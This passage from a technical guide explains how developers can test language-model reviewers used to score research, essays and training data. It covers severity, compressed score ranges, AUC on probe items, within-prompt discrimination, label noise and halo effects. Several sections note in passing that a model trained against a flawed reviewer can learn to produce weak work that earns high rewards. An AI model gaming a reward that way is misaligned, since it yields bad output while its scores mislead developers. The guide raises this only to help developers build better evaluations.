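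The developer should also check which criteria have the invalid scores, because the overall share of valid scores doesn't show this. Gemma 4 31B failed to return a usable score only 1.6 percent of the time, but 107 of its 137 missing scores were for correctness or completeness, the two criteria whose prompts also contained a reference answer. Running the calls again at temperature 0 gave the same failures.

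### Scores for research papers

Conference papers are a good test of compression because several people have already scored each one. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two models review 165 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The sample included about 50 clear rejections, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear acceptances. Alharbi removed the authors' names and averaged the scores from three reviews by each model.

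| Average score out of 10 | Clear rejections | Borderline | Clear accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Both models, text only | 7.0–7.2 | 7.0–7.2 | 7.0–7.2 |

The human averages had to differ between the groups, because Alharbi used the human scores to choose them. The models' averages barely differed. The models' scores may still have varied within each group, but that variation had little to do with what separated clear rejections from clear accepts. A developer who kept every paper with a model score of at least 6 would have kept most of the rejected ones.

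Showing the models the papers' figures raised the scores they gave in every group, by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL 72B and by 0.1 to 0.2 for Pixtral Large, but did not make them more selective.

Both models were well over a year old by the time of the audit, and an earlier comparison had found the same pattern in models of that generation. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,683 papers from two conferences into good, borderline and weak, and had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, review them. The scores were inflated and bunched together, mainly because the models overrated the borderline and weak papers.

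Newer models do better. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers from the same conference. The conference had rejected a third of the papers, accepted a third as posters and accepted a third as talks, which are rarer. The three groups covered similar topics.

| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
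|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers clearly higher than rejected ones. Gemini's scores were about two points too high, but its gap between accepted and rejected papers was as wide as the others'. Gemini was therefore lenient, whereas Alharbi's two models were close to useless for choosing papers. Averages alone would not show this difference, because either kind of reviewer can have an average score of 7.

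None of the three models' scores separated talks from posters. The human scores ranged from 0 to 10, but no model gave a 0 or a 10. The human scores did better partly because of the study's design. Each paper's human score was an average of several reviews, which the conference also used to make its decisions, while each model wrote only one review. Still, a developer who wants to train a model on the very best work needs scores that vary at the top, and the models' scores did not.

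The two ICLR studies used different prompts and samples, so newer models may not be the only reason for the better result. A developer should measure the distribution of a model's scores on the actual task rather than rely on the model's reputation or age.

### How far severity can vary

Sunkavalli's essay audit gives the most detailed measurements of severity. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, which prevents choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. The main part used 977 Portuguese essays on eight topics, chosen to cover the range of human scores. Twelve models each scored every essay three times, so differences between their averages could not come from scoring different essays.

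Of the twelve reviewers, only Llama 3.3 70B was lenient, averaging 30 points above the human scores on the 1,000-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, averaging 189 points below them. The gap between the two is 219 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 212 to 226 from resampling the essays. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them. They may be too generous or too strict, which would shift all twelve reviewers' measured severity by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged.

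Two trained raters had also scored each of the English essays. On average, the two raters differed by at most 1 percent of the score range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15 to 33 percent. The gap tends to be wider among eleven reviewers than between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which correct for this. The models' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

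Severity matters whenever a developer uses a fixed cutoff. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the Portuguese essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, which was 148 points too low on average. A developer who used Nova Lite to filter training data at that mark would lose more than half of the data because of the model's severity.

A reviewer's severity on one task does not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were at opposite ends of the panel in severity on the Portuguese essays, but they were almost equally harsh on the English essays, scoring 19 and 18 percent of the score range below the trained raters. Even on the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some models' severity considerably. Temperature had little effect, moving the average by no more than 9 points.

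### Why correlation does not reveal severity

The twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores despite their very different severities. The formula for correlation explains why. If $s_i$ is the reviewer's score for item $i$, $h_i$ is the human score, and a bar marks an average, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(h_i - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}}$$

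The reviewer's scores enter only as distances from their own average, and a steady offset leaves those distances unchanged.

Correlation also does not detect uniform compression. If a reviewer's scores all move halfway toward their average, the numerator and denominator of $r$ both halve, so $r$ does not change. Rank correlation does not detect either fault, because neither changes the order of the items. But correlation falls when compression creates ties, because items that differ in quality then have the same score.

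Some measures of agreement are partly sensitive to severity. Quadratically weighted kappa, a common choice for essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. In Sunkavalli's audit, kappa was 0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 30 points too high, and 0.35 for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 147 points too low. A reader can't tell from these two values that the models were 177 points apart, or which was harsher, but the mean difference from trusted scores shows both.

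Lyu and Thompson found the same problem on workplace tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and one version of their trained Qwen model ordered answers about equally well, with accuracies of 59.5 and 59.6 percent. But Claude rated only 3 percent of the answers 7 or higher, while Qwen rated about 90 percent that high.

### Compression and regression to the mean

A developer might check for compression by sorting items by their human scores and seeing whether the reviewer scores the weakest too high and the strongest too low. Sunkavalli found this pattern when twelve models scored Portuguese essays. The models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Their scores were about 88 points too low on average, so after correcting for that, they were about 150 points too high for the weakest fifth and 128 points too low for the strongest.

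Perfectly accurate reviewers would produce some of this pattern too, because human scores contain errors. Some essays with the lowest human scores deserved better but had a harsh or careless rater, so the true quality of the lowest-scored essays is higher, on average, than their scores. The reverse is true of the highest-scored essays, some of which were scored too high. This effect is called regression to the mean.

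Suppose a share $\rho$ of the variance in human scores reflects real quality, and the rest is random error. In the standard case, where both follow bell curves, the average quality of the items with human score $h$ is

$$\mu + \rho\,(h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all human scores. If $\mu$ is 600 and $\rho$ is 0.7, essays with a human score of 400 have an average quality of 460, and essays with a score of 800 have an average quality of 740. A perfect reviewer would appear 60 points too generous to the first group and 60 points too harsh to the second.

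A second, independent human score for each item solves the problem. The developer sorts the items into groups by one person's scores, then compares the reviewer's scores with the other person's. The second person's errors did not affect the sorting, so they average out within each group, and an accurate reviewer shows no pattern across the groups.

Sunkavalli did this with the four sets of English essays. All eleven models still showed compression in two of the sets. Compression was absent in a third set and reversed in the fourth, which contained long narratives. Compression is therefore real on some tasks, but the Portuguese figures probably overstate it. Adding a constant to a reviewer's scores does not correct compression, because the error depends on the quality of the item.

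### When the items really are alike

A narrow distribution is correct if the items have nearly the same quality. A reviewer that gave 8 to six equally good proposals would be scoring them accurately. Statistics that depend on the spread of scores have the same limitation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* points out that a reliability figure depends on how varied the scored items are as well as on the reviewer.

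One common measure of reliability is the variance between items divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between repeated calls. Sunkavalli's estimates of these variances for the Portuguese essays were 13,716 and 1,877, which give a reliability of 0.88. If the variance between essays had been a quarter as large, the same models with the same noise would have had a reliability of 0.65.

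A reviewer with a narrow distribution can be tested on a sample that contains weak, middling and strong work. If the scores spread out, the original items caused the narrow distribution; otherwise the reviewer did. Alharbi used such a sample, with equal groups of rejected, borderline and accepted papers, and the invented panel uses one too. B gave the panel's three weak proposals 8, 8 and 7, so the quality of the set doesn't explain its 8s.

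In the dental-coaching study, 35 answers that broke off early provided an accidental test of this kind. Most had repeated or unrelated text at the end. GPT-6.1 Sol had given nearly every answer full marks for following instructions, but its average fell from 0.99 to 0.71 on these answers, so its high scores on the other answers may have been fair. Granite 4.2 30B had given almost every answer full marks for relevance, and its average hardly changed on the broken ones, from 0.99 to 0.98. The other four reviewers lowered their relevance scores by between 0.37 and 0.55, which shows that Granite's narrow distribution on relevance was a fault in the reviewer.

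The sample should include middling work as well as excellent and terrible work. Without middling work, a reviewer that uses only two scores looks perfect. The three newer models in the ICLR study would also have looked better if the sample had contained only rejected papers and papers accepted as talks.

A deliberately mixed sample usually varies more than the items the reviewer will later score, so the standard deviations of the reviewer's scores on the two sets are not comparable, and the developer should measure both. Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare several outputs for the same prompt, and those outputs may be very similar. A reviewer can do well on the mixed sample and still give all of these outputs the same score. The developer can check for this directly by measuring how often outputs for the same prompt receive tied scores.

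### Repairing a narrow distribution

The easiest fix is to describe the levels of the scale better. If most items get an 8, the description of an 8 probably fits most of them, and the developer can state what a 9 requires and which faults reduce an item to a 6. Lyu and Thompson added a rubric to a prompt that already contained scored examples. The Qwen model's average had been 1.58 points below the workers', and the rubric reduced the gap to 0.72, but the model's accuracy at ordering answers fell from 63.4 to 61.5 percent.

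A finer scale can still leave many ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67 percent of the pairs were tied. When the same model compared the answers directly, 4 percent of pairs were tied, against 60 percent when it scored them separately, and it made better choices. The separate scores missed many differences that the model could detect by direct comparison. Direct comparison is therefore an alternative when ties persist, but it requires many more calls.

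Changing the scale also changes the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5 mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted the results to a range from 0 to 100. On the other scales, 14.2 percent of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a scale from 0 to 5. The choice of scale mattered more for tasks that needed a judgement of quality than for tasks with a checkable answer. Wider ranges generally gave steadier scores, but on an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, more than 80 percent of the scores moved by more than 10 points.

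Li and colleagues found that scores agreed best with people's on a 0–5 scale, so a wider range is not automatically more accurate. A practical approach is to choose a scale with whole-number ends, use it for every reviewer, and recompute the statistics after any change. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the range and how the scores were read along with the results, because both are part of the measurement.

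Probability-weighted scores can recover differences that the written scores hide. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues that keeping only the most likely score loses information, because different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely score. Suppose B gives Strong 1 a probability of 0.6 for an 8 and 0.4 for a 9, and gives Weak 1 a probability of 0.6 for an 8 and 0.4 for a 7. Both written scores are 8, but the weighted means are 8.4 and 7.6. If B instead gives an 8 a probability of 0.99 for both, the weighted means are also nearly equal, so weighting does little to separate them. Asking for the score without written reasoning may help, because Wang and colleagues found that reasoning first concentrates the probabilities on one score.

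Rescaling does not fix a reviewer that gives nearly every proposal the same score. A common way to put reviewers on the same scale is to subtract each one's mean and divide by its standard deviation. For B, this turns the five 8s into +0.45 and the single 7 into −2.24. The proposal that scored 7 would receive a heavy penalty for a one-point difference that might disappear if the developer reran the call.

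## Testing whether a reviewer tells good work from weak

Reviewer C in the invented panel passed the check of its score distribution, although its scores are nearly worthless. To catch a reviewer like C, the developer mixes probe items of known quality in with the ordinary items, has the reviewer score them all as usual, and checks whether the good probes scored higher than the weak ones.

### Building the probe items

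The most direct way to test a reviewer is on work that experts have already graded. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1, nearly always without seeing its source. Rating a short critique took them 5 to 15 minutes.

One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and three experts gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique starts with the same words but correctly places the hidden moral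 claim in the second premise. It got 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 accepted the bad objection and gave it 1.0 for correctness. The two critiques make good probe items because they are so similar in style and subject that a reviewer has to follow the argument to tell them apart.

The developer can do without experts when questions have checkable answers. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) started with hard questions that had known solutions. They had one strong model answer each question several times and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. This produced 350 pairs of right and wrong answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Using two models would have been simpler, but the weaker model would often have written the wrong answers, and a reviewer could have recognised them by their style. However, pairs written by one model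 may be unusually hard for that same model to review.

Automatic checking can also mislabel items. Tan and colleagues found that their checker rejected some correct answers because of small formatting differences. They therefore had another model check the answers as well, and dropped any on which the two checks disagreed.

A third source is a good item that the developer damages on purpose. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this in five simple ways: cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names, and padding the text with repeated sentences. Padding is especially useful because it makes the copy longer but worse, so a reviewer that rewards length will prefer the copy to the original. For a research proposal, the developer might remove the control group from the study design.

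A language model can plant subtler flaws, but a person should check them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that has a model rewrite an answer so that it breaks the rubric. For records of AI agents at work, the researchers had to correct 14 of the 16 damaged versions by hand. Three of the four reviewers they tested then each judged 14 of the 16 correctly, and the fourth, Claude Opus 4.5, judged 11. With so few items, that difference could easily be due to chance.

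The same tool also makes copies with harmless changes, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or lengthening the text without adding content. These copies are controls, and their scores should stay the same. Without them, a reviewer that marks down any edited text would seem good at finding damage. In the small samples that Dev and colleagues tried, layout changes generally shifted the reviewers' scores more than paraphrases did.

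Some reviewers fail to tell good answers from weak ones even when the answers were written to differ in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had one model write 493 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair meant to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it. The reviewer, Qwen2.5 7B, changed its verdict in the intended direction for 37.7 percent of the pairs and in the opposite direction for 17.8 percent. Qwen2.5 7B is small and old, but developers still use models of that size because they are cheap.

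### Making the test hard enough

A benchmark of German law exams shows how much simple controls can establish. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, had three models score essays on 81 public-law cases. Each reviewer received the case, the essay and a reference solution, and the median of the three scores became the essay's score out of 100. For every case, the researchers also submitted three controls in place of an essay:

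| Control | Panel's score |
|---|---|
| The reference solution itself | 100 in all 81 cases |
| The reference solution to a different case | 0 |
| A restatement of the facts of the case | 0 |

The solution to a different case is a good control because it is expert legal writing, well organised and full of citations. A reviewer that rewards the look of a good legal opinion would score it highly even though it answers the wrong case.

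Zubaer and colleagues warn that these controls are the easy cases. A reviewer with the reference solution can spot a solution to the wrong case without legal judgement. The controls test the two ends of the scale but don't show whether an essay with 60 points is better than one with 40. To test the middle, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, grade 21 of the essays. It ranked them much as the panel did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But Claude's score rose by only 5.6 points on average for every 10-point rise in the panel's score. Its comments suggest that the panel was too forgiving of invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions. No human graded the essays, so part of the gap may come from Claude being too strict.

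Crudely damaged copies have the same weakness as these controls. Almost any reviewer will notice that half of a proposal is missing, so nearly every reviewer will pass a test made of such copies. Even a single planted error can be too easy to find. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 2,092 pairs of short answers that differed in one error, and rewrite errors that looked too obvious. Most of the seven reviewers still chose the better answer more than 90 percent of the time on most kinds of error. On a harder set of 139 pairs, their accuracy ranged from 51 to 76 percent.

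The harder set also showed that reviewers miss different kinds of flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall, but when the flaw was a missing qualification, it chose the better answer only 37 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker reviewers overall, did so 57 percent of the time. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 30 such pairs. A developer who plants only false statements would not find this problem, so probe items should include omissions, and the developer should look at the results for each kind of flaw separately.

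Building a hard set from the items that some reviewers got wrong is unfair to those reviewers, because their mistakes decided what went into it. The researchers avoided this by building the 139 harder pairs without looking at the reviewers' errors. Difficulty also depends on the model that plants the flaws. Reviewers caught Claude's planted errors up to 40 percentage points less often than GPT-4o's, even when both sets had the same rating for subtlety. A developer can therefore compare reviewers only if they are tested on the same probe items.

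Finally, good and weak items should not differ in an obvious way unrelated to quality. In Cooper and colleagues' data, model-written critiques are mostly weak, and long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong. A reviewer could do well on the whole set by recognising who wrote each critique. Taking the good and weak items from the same source, at similar lengths, prevents this.

### Measuring discrimination with AUC

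The usual summary of such a test is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen good item outscores a randomly chosen weak one, with ties counted as half. The name stands for "area under the curve", after a graph that gives the same number. With $n_g$ good items and $n_w$ weak ones,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the good item scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_g \, n_w}$$

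A perfect reviewer has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the reviewer tends to prefer the weak items.

The invented panel scores three strong and three weak proposals, which make nine pairs of one strong and one weak proposal. A win for the strong proposal counts as one point and a tie as half a point. Reviewer B gave the strong ones 8, 8 and 8 and the weak ones 8, 8 and 7. Each strong proposal ties with two weak ones and beats the third, which earns 2 points out of 3, so B gets 6 out of 9. Reviewer C gave the strong ones 6, 9 and 3 and the weak ones 7, 2 and 8. The 6 beats only the 2, the 9 beats all three, and the 3 beats only the 2, so C gets 5 out of 9.

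| Reviewer (invented) | Pairs won, with ties as half | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| B | 6 of 9 | 0.67 |
| C | 5 of 9 | 0.56 |
| D | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| E | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |

D's harsh scoring doesn't lower its AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. C performs close to chance. B does a little better than C, but its whole advantage over chance comes from a single score of 7.

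Six proposals are enough to show how the AUC is calculated, but too few to test a reviewer. A reviewer that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of getting an AUC of 1, and among five such reviewers there is a 23 percent chance that at least one would. With 50 good and 50 weak items, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the true value probably lies between 0.71 and 0.89. With 200 of each, the standard error is about 0.02.

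Comparing two reviewers takes fewer items than these figures suggest, because both score the same items and an unusually hard item tends to lower both AUCs. The developer can draw many random samples from the probe items, with repeats allowed, and see how much the difference between the two AUCs varies. If the weak items are damaged copies of the good ones, the developer should draw each original together with its copy.

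A single AUC for good against weak work can also hide problems distinguishing work at the top of the scale, such as the newer models' failure to separate ICLR talks from posters. If the probe items come in more than two grades, the developer should compute separate AUCs for excellent against good work and for good against middling work.

### Different prompts and the same prompt

A reviewer can get a good AUC by scoring how easy the prompt is, even if it can't tell good answers from weak ones on the same prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has three good answers and one weak one, a hard prompt has one good answer and three weak ones, and a reviewer gives every answer to the easy prompt an 8 and every answer to the hard prompt a 4. Over all 16 pairs of a good and a weak answer, its AUC is 0.75. Within either prompt, all the scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5.

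This happens with real data. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer. The study then picked the answer with the highest score for each prompt, choosing at random among ties, and measured how much this improved on picking at random:

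$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{Q_{\text{picked}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $Q$ is the average reference score of the answers a method picks. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many developers would accept, but choosing answers by those scores captured only 21 percent of the possible gain. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for random choice.

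The reason is that most of the variation was between prompts. To see this, split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's distance from that average. The overall correlation is then the sum of two parts:

$$r = r_b\sqrt{B_s B_q} + r_w\sqrt{W_s W_q}$$

The first part comes from differences between prompts and the second from differences between answers to the same prompt. $B_s$ and $W_s$ are the shares of the variance in the reviewer's scores between and within prompts, $B_q$ and $W_q$ are the same shares for the reference scores, and $r_b$ and $r_w$ are the correlations at each level. In this study, 26 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 19 percent of the variance in the reference scores lay within prompts, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. The second part is therefore $0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 came from agreement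 about which prompts had better answers on average, which doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt.

Easy probe items make the overall correlation even more misleading. The data contained a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain from 21 to 67 percent, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart.

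The study repeated the original test with five reviewers on 500 of the prompts:

| Reviewer | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every reviewer did worse within prompts than overall, but GPT-5.2 did well on both, so the problem depends heavily on the reviewer. The study took its reference scores from an earlier data set, and those scores contain errors.

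Rescaling the scores to match the reference scores, without changing their order, raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but left the share of the gain almost unchanged. Direct comparison did not reliably help either, although it had helped GPT-5 choose between two answers. With four answers and GPT-4.1 mini as the reviewer, comparing every pair captured 12 percent of the gain, while scoring the answers separately captured 26 percent. Separate scoring also appeared to do better in a smaller pilot with GPT-5.

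Which figure matters depends on how the developer will use the scores. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm often subtracts the average score for a prompt from each answer's score and reinforces the answers that are above average. If a reviewer scores four answers to a prompt 6, 7, 7 and 8, the algorithm uses −1, 0, 0 and +1, the same numbers it would use if the scores were 4, 5, 5 and 6. The subtraction removes anything the reviewer gets right about the prompt as a whole, so only its ability to distinguish between answers to the same prompt matters.

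The study did not train any models, but one of its pilots resembles this situation, because all four answers to each prompt came from the same model with the same instructions. GPT-4.1 mini's overall correlation was 0.70, but it captured 2 percent of the gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, so the exact figure means little. The result is still a good reason to build probe items from several outputs of the model the developer plans to train.

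Filtering a data set involves comparing answers to different prompts, so overall discrimination matters more there. But a reviewer that mostly recognises easy prompts will fill the filtered set with them. It is therefore safest to compute the AUC both overall and within prompts. For the within-prompt AUC, the developer compares good answers only with weak answers to the same prompt, then averages over prompts.

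### Weak work with top scores

AUC is an average over pairs, so it can be high even if a few weak items get excellent scores. Those items can do a lot of damage in training, because a model that learns to produce them will get high rewards for bad work.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked for such items among Cooper and colleagues' critiques. The reviewer, Qwen 3.6 27B, rated each critique with a single digit, and the researchers used the probability-weighted mean. One part of the held-out test data contained 100 critiques with an expert rating of 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave the 58 model-written ones an average of 0.72 and rated 29 percent of them 0.9 or higher. It overrated the 42 human-written ones less, giving them an average of 0.62 and rating 10 percent of them 0.9 or higher.

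The figure for model-written critiques is probably higher than it would be for ordinary work. The data set's builders included some critiques because earlier model reviewers had rated them highly, so the set contains more weak but convincing critiques than usual.

The researchers then trained the model on the experts' ratings. For each critique, the training shifted the model's probabilities towards digits near the expert's rating, so it penalized a near miss less than a large error. After training, the model rated none of the 100 junk critiques at 0.9 or more.

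This result alone could mean that the trained model gave fewer high scores to everything, so the researchers also measured how well it ranked critiques of the same text. Each pair ranked in the wrong order counts as an error, weighted by the difference between the two expert ratings, so reversing a 0.9 and a 0.1 counts eight times as much as reversing a 0.5 and a 0.4. Training reduced this error in all five splits of the data into training and test sets, and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. In one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training reduced it to 0.053.

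The model might have learned only to distrust the style of model-written text. The improvement persisted when the researchers had the critiques reworded, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. However, a reworded critique can keep other surface features. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, with the trained model doing worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions. Longer training improved the Mandarin results in the one division where the researchers tried it.

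A developer can count the weak probe items that score near the top without making extra calls, and can report that count next to the AUC for every reviewer.

### Reviewers that exaggerate the gap between systems

Probe items often come from several AI systems, some stronger than others. To study how reviewers handle such a mixture, *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) had 48 reviewers score 63 systems' answers to 500 instructions, then compared the results with human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Forty of the reviewers came from pairing 10 language models with four scoring methods each, and the other 8 were reward models.

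Some reviewers exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems. Where people preferred the stronger system's answer about 80 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 405B often preferred it more than 90 percent of the time. Gera and colleagues call such reviewers "decisive" and found that they tended to rank the systems more accurately (a correlation of 0.55). A wider gap takes less data to detect. For example, a system that wins 80 percent of comparisons will win at least two out of three about 90 percent of the time, while one that wins 90 percent will do so about 97 percent of the time.

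For scoring single items, it can be a fault if a reviewer prefers the stronger system more often than people do. Suppose people prefer the stronger system's answer on 80 prompts out of 100, and the reviewer prefers it on 90. The weaker system gave the better answer on 20 prompts, and the reviewer recognised at most 10 of these. Such a reviewer may be responding to the typical style of a strong system. If so, it would reward a bad answer in that style.

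A more favourable explanation is that the human preferences came from many people with different tastes, and their disagreement pulls the human figure towards 50 percent. If so, the reviewer may be closer to the truth than the 80 percent suggests. Gera and colleagues could not settle which explanation was right. The exaggeration was greatest when models scored by choosing a verbal label such as "Good", and absent when the researchers took scores from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

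The models are from 2024, so their individual results are out of date, but probe items still have the same problem. If all the good items come from a strong system and all the weak ones from a weak system, a reviewer can get a perfect AUC by recognising the system instead of judging the work. The set should include the strong system's failures and the weak system's successes.

### When the experts disagree

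One objection is that expert grades are themselves unreliable. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many examiners regraded the same law exams. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. If some of the labels on the probe items are wrong, even a perfect reviewer will seem to make mistakes.

The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a share $f$ of the items labelled good are really weak, and the same share of those labelled weak are really good. If the mislabelled items are otherwise typical, a reviewer with a true AUC of $A$ will have a measured AUC of

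$$0.5 + (1 - 2f)(A - 0.5)$$

If a random 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect reviewer has a measured AUC of 0.90, and a reviewer with a true AUC of 0.80 has a measured AUC of 0.74. A reviewer that guesses at random still scores 0.5. Random label errors therefore shrink the differences between reviewers but do not, on average, change their order.

Agreement between experts shows how high a reviewer could reasonably score. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had three people compare each of 1,994 answers with a correct reference answer and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

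$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two raters agree on 90 percent of the items and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.8. The average kappa between two of the human raters was 0.801.

Of the 54 models that Han and colleagues tested, 36 gave scores that correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average human score. Only 27 of those also agreed with the individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Some of the other nine may have ranked the answers well but scored them too harshly or too generously. The highest kappa for any model was about 0.81, roughly the human level.

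That yardstick applies only to Han and colleagues' task, checking an answer against a reference, which is much easier than judging a research proposal. The two expert panels that scored the Swedish proposals had a correlation of only 0.62. A correlation of 0.6 would be poor on Han and colleagues' task, but a model that reached it on the proposals would be doing about as well as a second panel of experts.

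The average of three experts' grades contains less error than one expert's grade, so a model measured against the average has an unfair advantage over a person measured against a single colleague. To avoid this, the developer can set one expert aside, label the probe items with the remaining experts' grades, and compute the AUC of both the model and that expert against those labels. Repeating this for each expert gives a range of human AUCs to compare with the model's.

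Better labels also help. When Cooper and colleagues' experts differed widely, they discussed the item, and an expert who had overlooked something could add a new rating. The original rating stayed in the data, preserving the evidence of disagreement. Experts can also disagree about parts of a judgement but agree overall. Four of them rated the strength of one critique of approval voting from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35, so the overall rating is the more dependable label for that item.

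Keeping only the items on which all the experts agree removes much of the noise, but those items tend to be easy. It works better to combine clear cases, cases the experts found difficult and, where the task allows, items with checkable answers. Checkable answers matter because experts can share a mistaken preference, such as a liking for confident writing, and a model with the same preference would agree with them closely and still be wrong.

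## Checking that each criterion is scored on its own

Reviewer E in the invented panel gave every strong proposal a higher correctness score than every weak one, but it may not have been scoring correctness. If the strong proposals were also better written, E's correctness scores could reflect a single general impression of each proposal. This halo effect would not show up in the distribution of E's scores or in E's AUC, so the developer has to test for it separately.

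Halo matters when a developer relies on the separate scores. If the developer weights correctness three times as heavily as clarity, but a reviewer gives both the same score based on one overall impression, the weights have no effect. The problem can be worse in training, because a model that learns to write more clearly would also earn higher correctness scores without being correct more often.

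### Why a high correlation does not prove halo

A high correlation between a reviewer's scores on different criteria may indicate halo, but it can also happen because work that is good in one way is often good in others. A researcher who designs a sound study usually understands it well enough to explain it clearly, so an accurate reviewer's correctness and clarity scores would also rise and fall together.

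Human ratings of different criteria can also be very highly correlated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between people's ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot answers. The correlation alone can't show whether the raters had halo, the two qualities really go together, or both.

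A simple model shows why. Suppose a reviewer's score for each criterion equals the item's quality on that criterion plus a fraction $\ell$ of its quality on the other one:

$$s_1 = q_1 + \ell q_2 \qquad s_2 = q_2 + \ell q_1$$

If the two qualities vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the scores is

$$\frac{\rho\,(1+\ell^2) + 2\ell}{1 + \ell^2 + 2\ell\rho}$$

Scores on two criteria will correlate at 0.6 if a reviewer with no halo ($\ell = 0$) scores items whose qualities correlate at 0.6, or if a reviewer with considerable halo ($\ell = 1/3$) scores items whose qualities are unrelated. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs people's scores for comparison, a separate measure of overall quality, or an experiment that changes one quality without changing the other.

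### Comparing the correlations with people's

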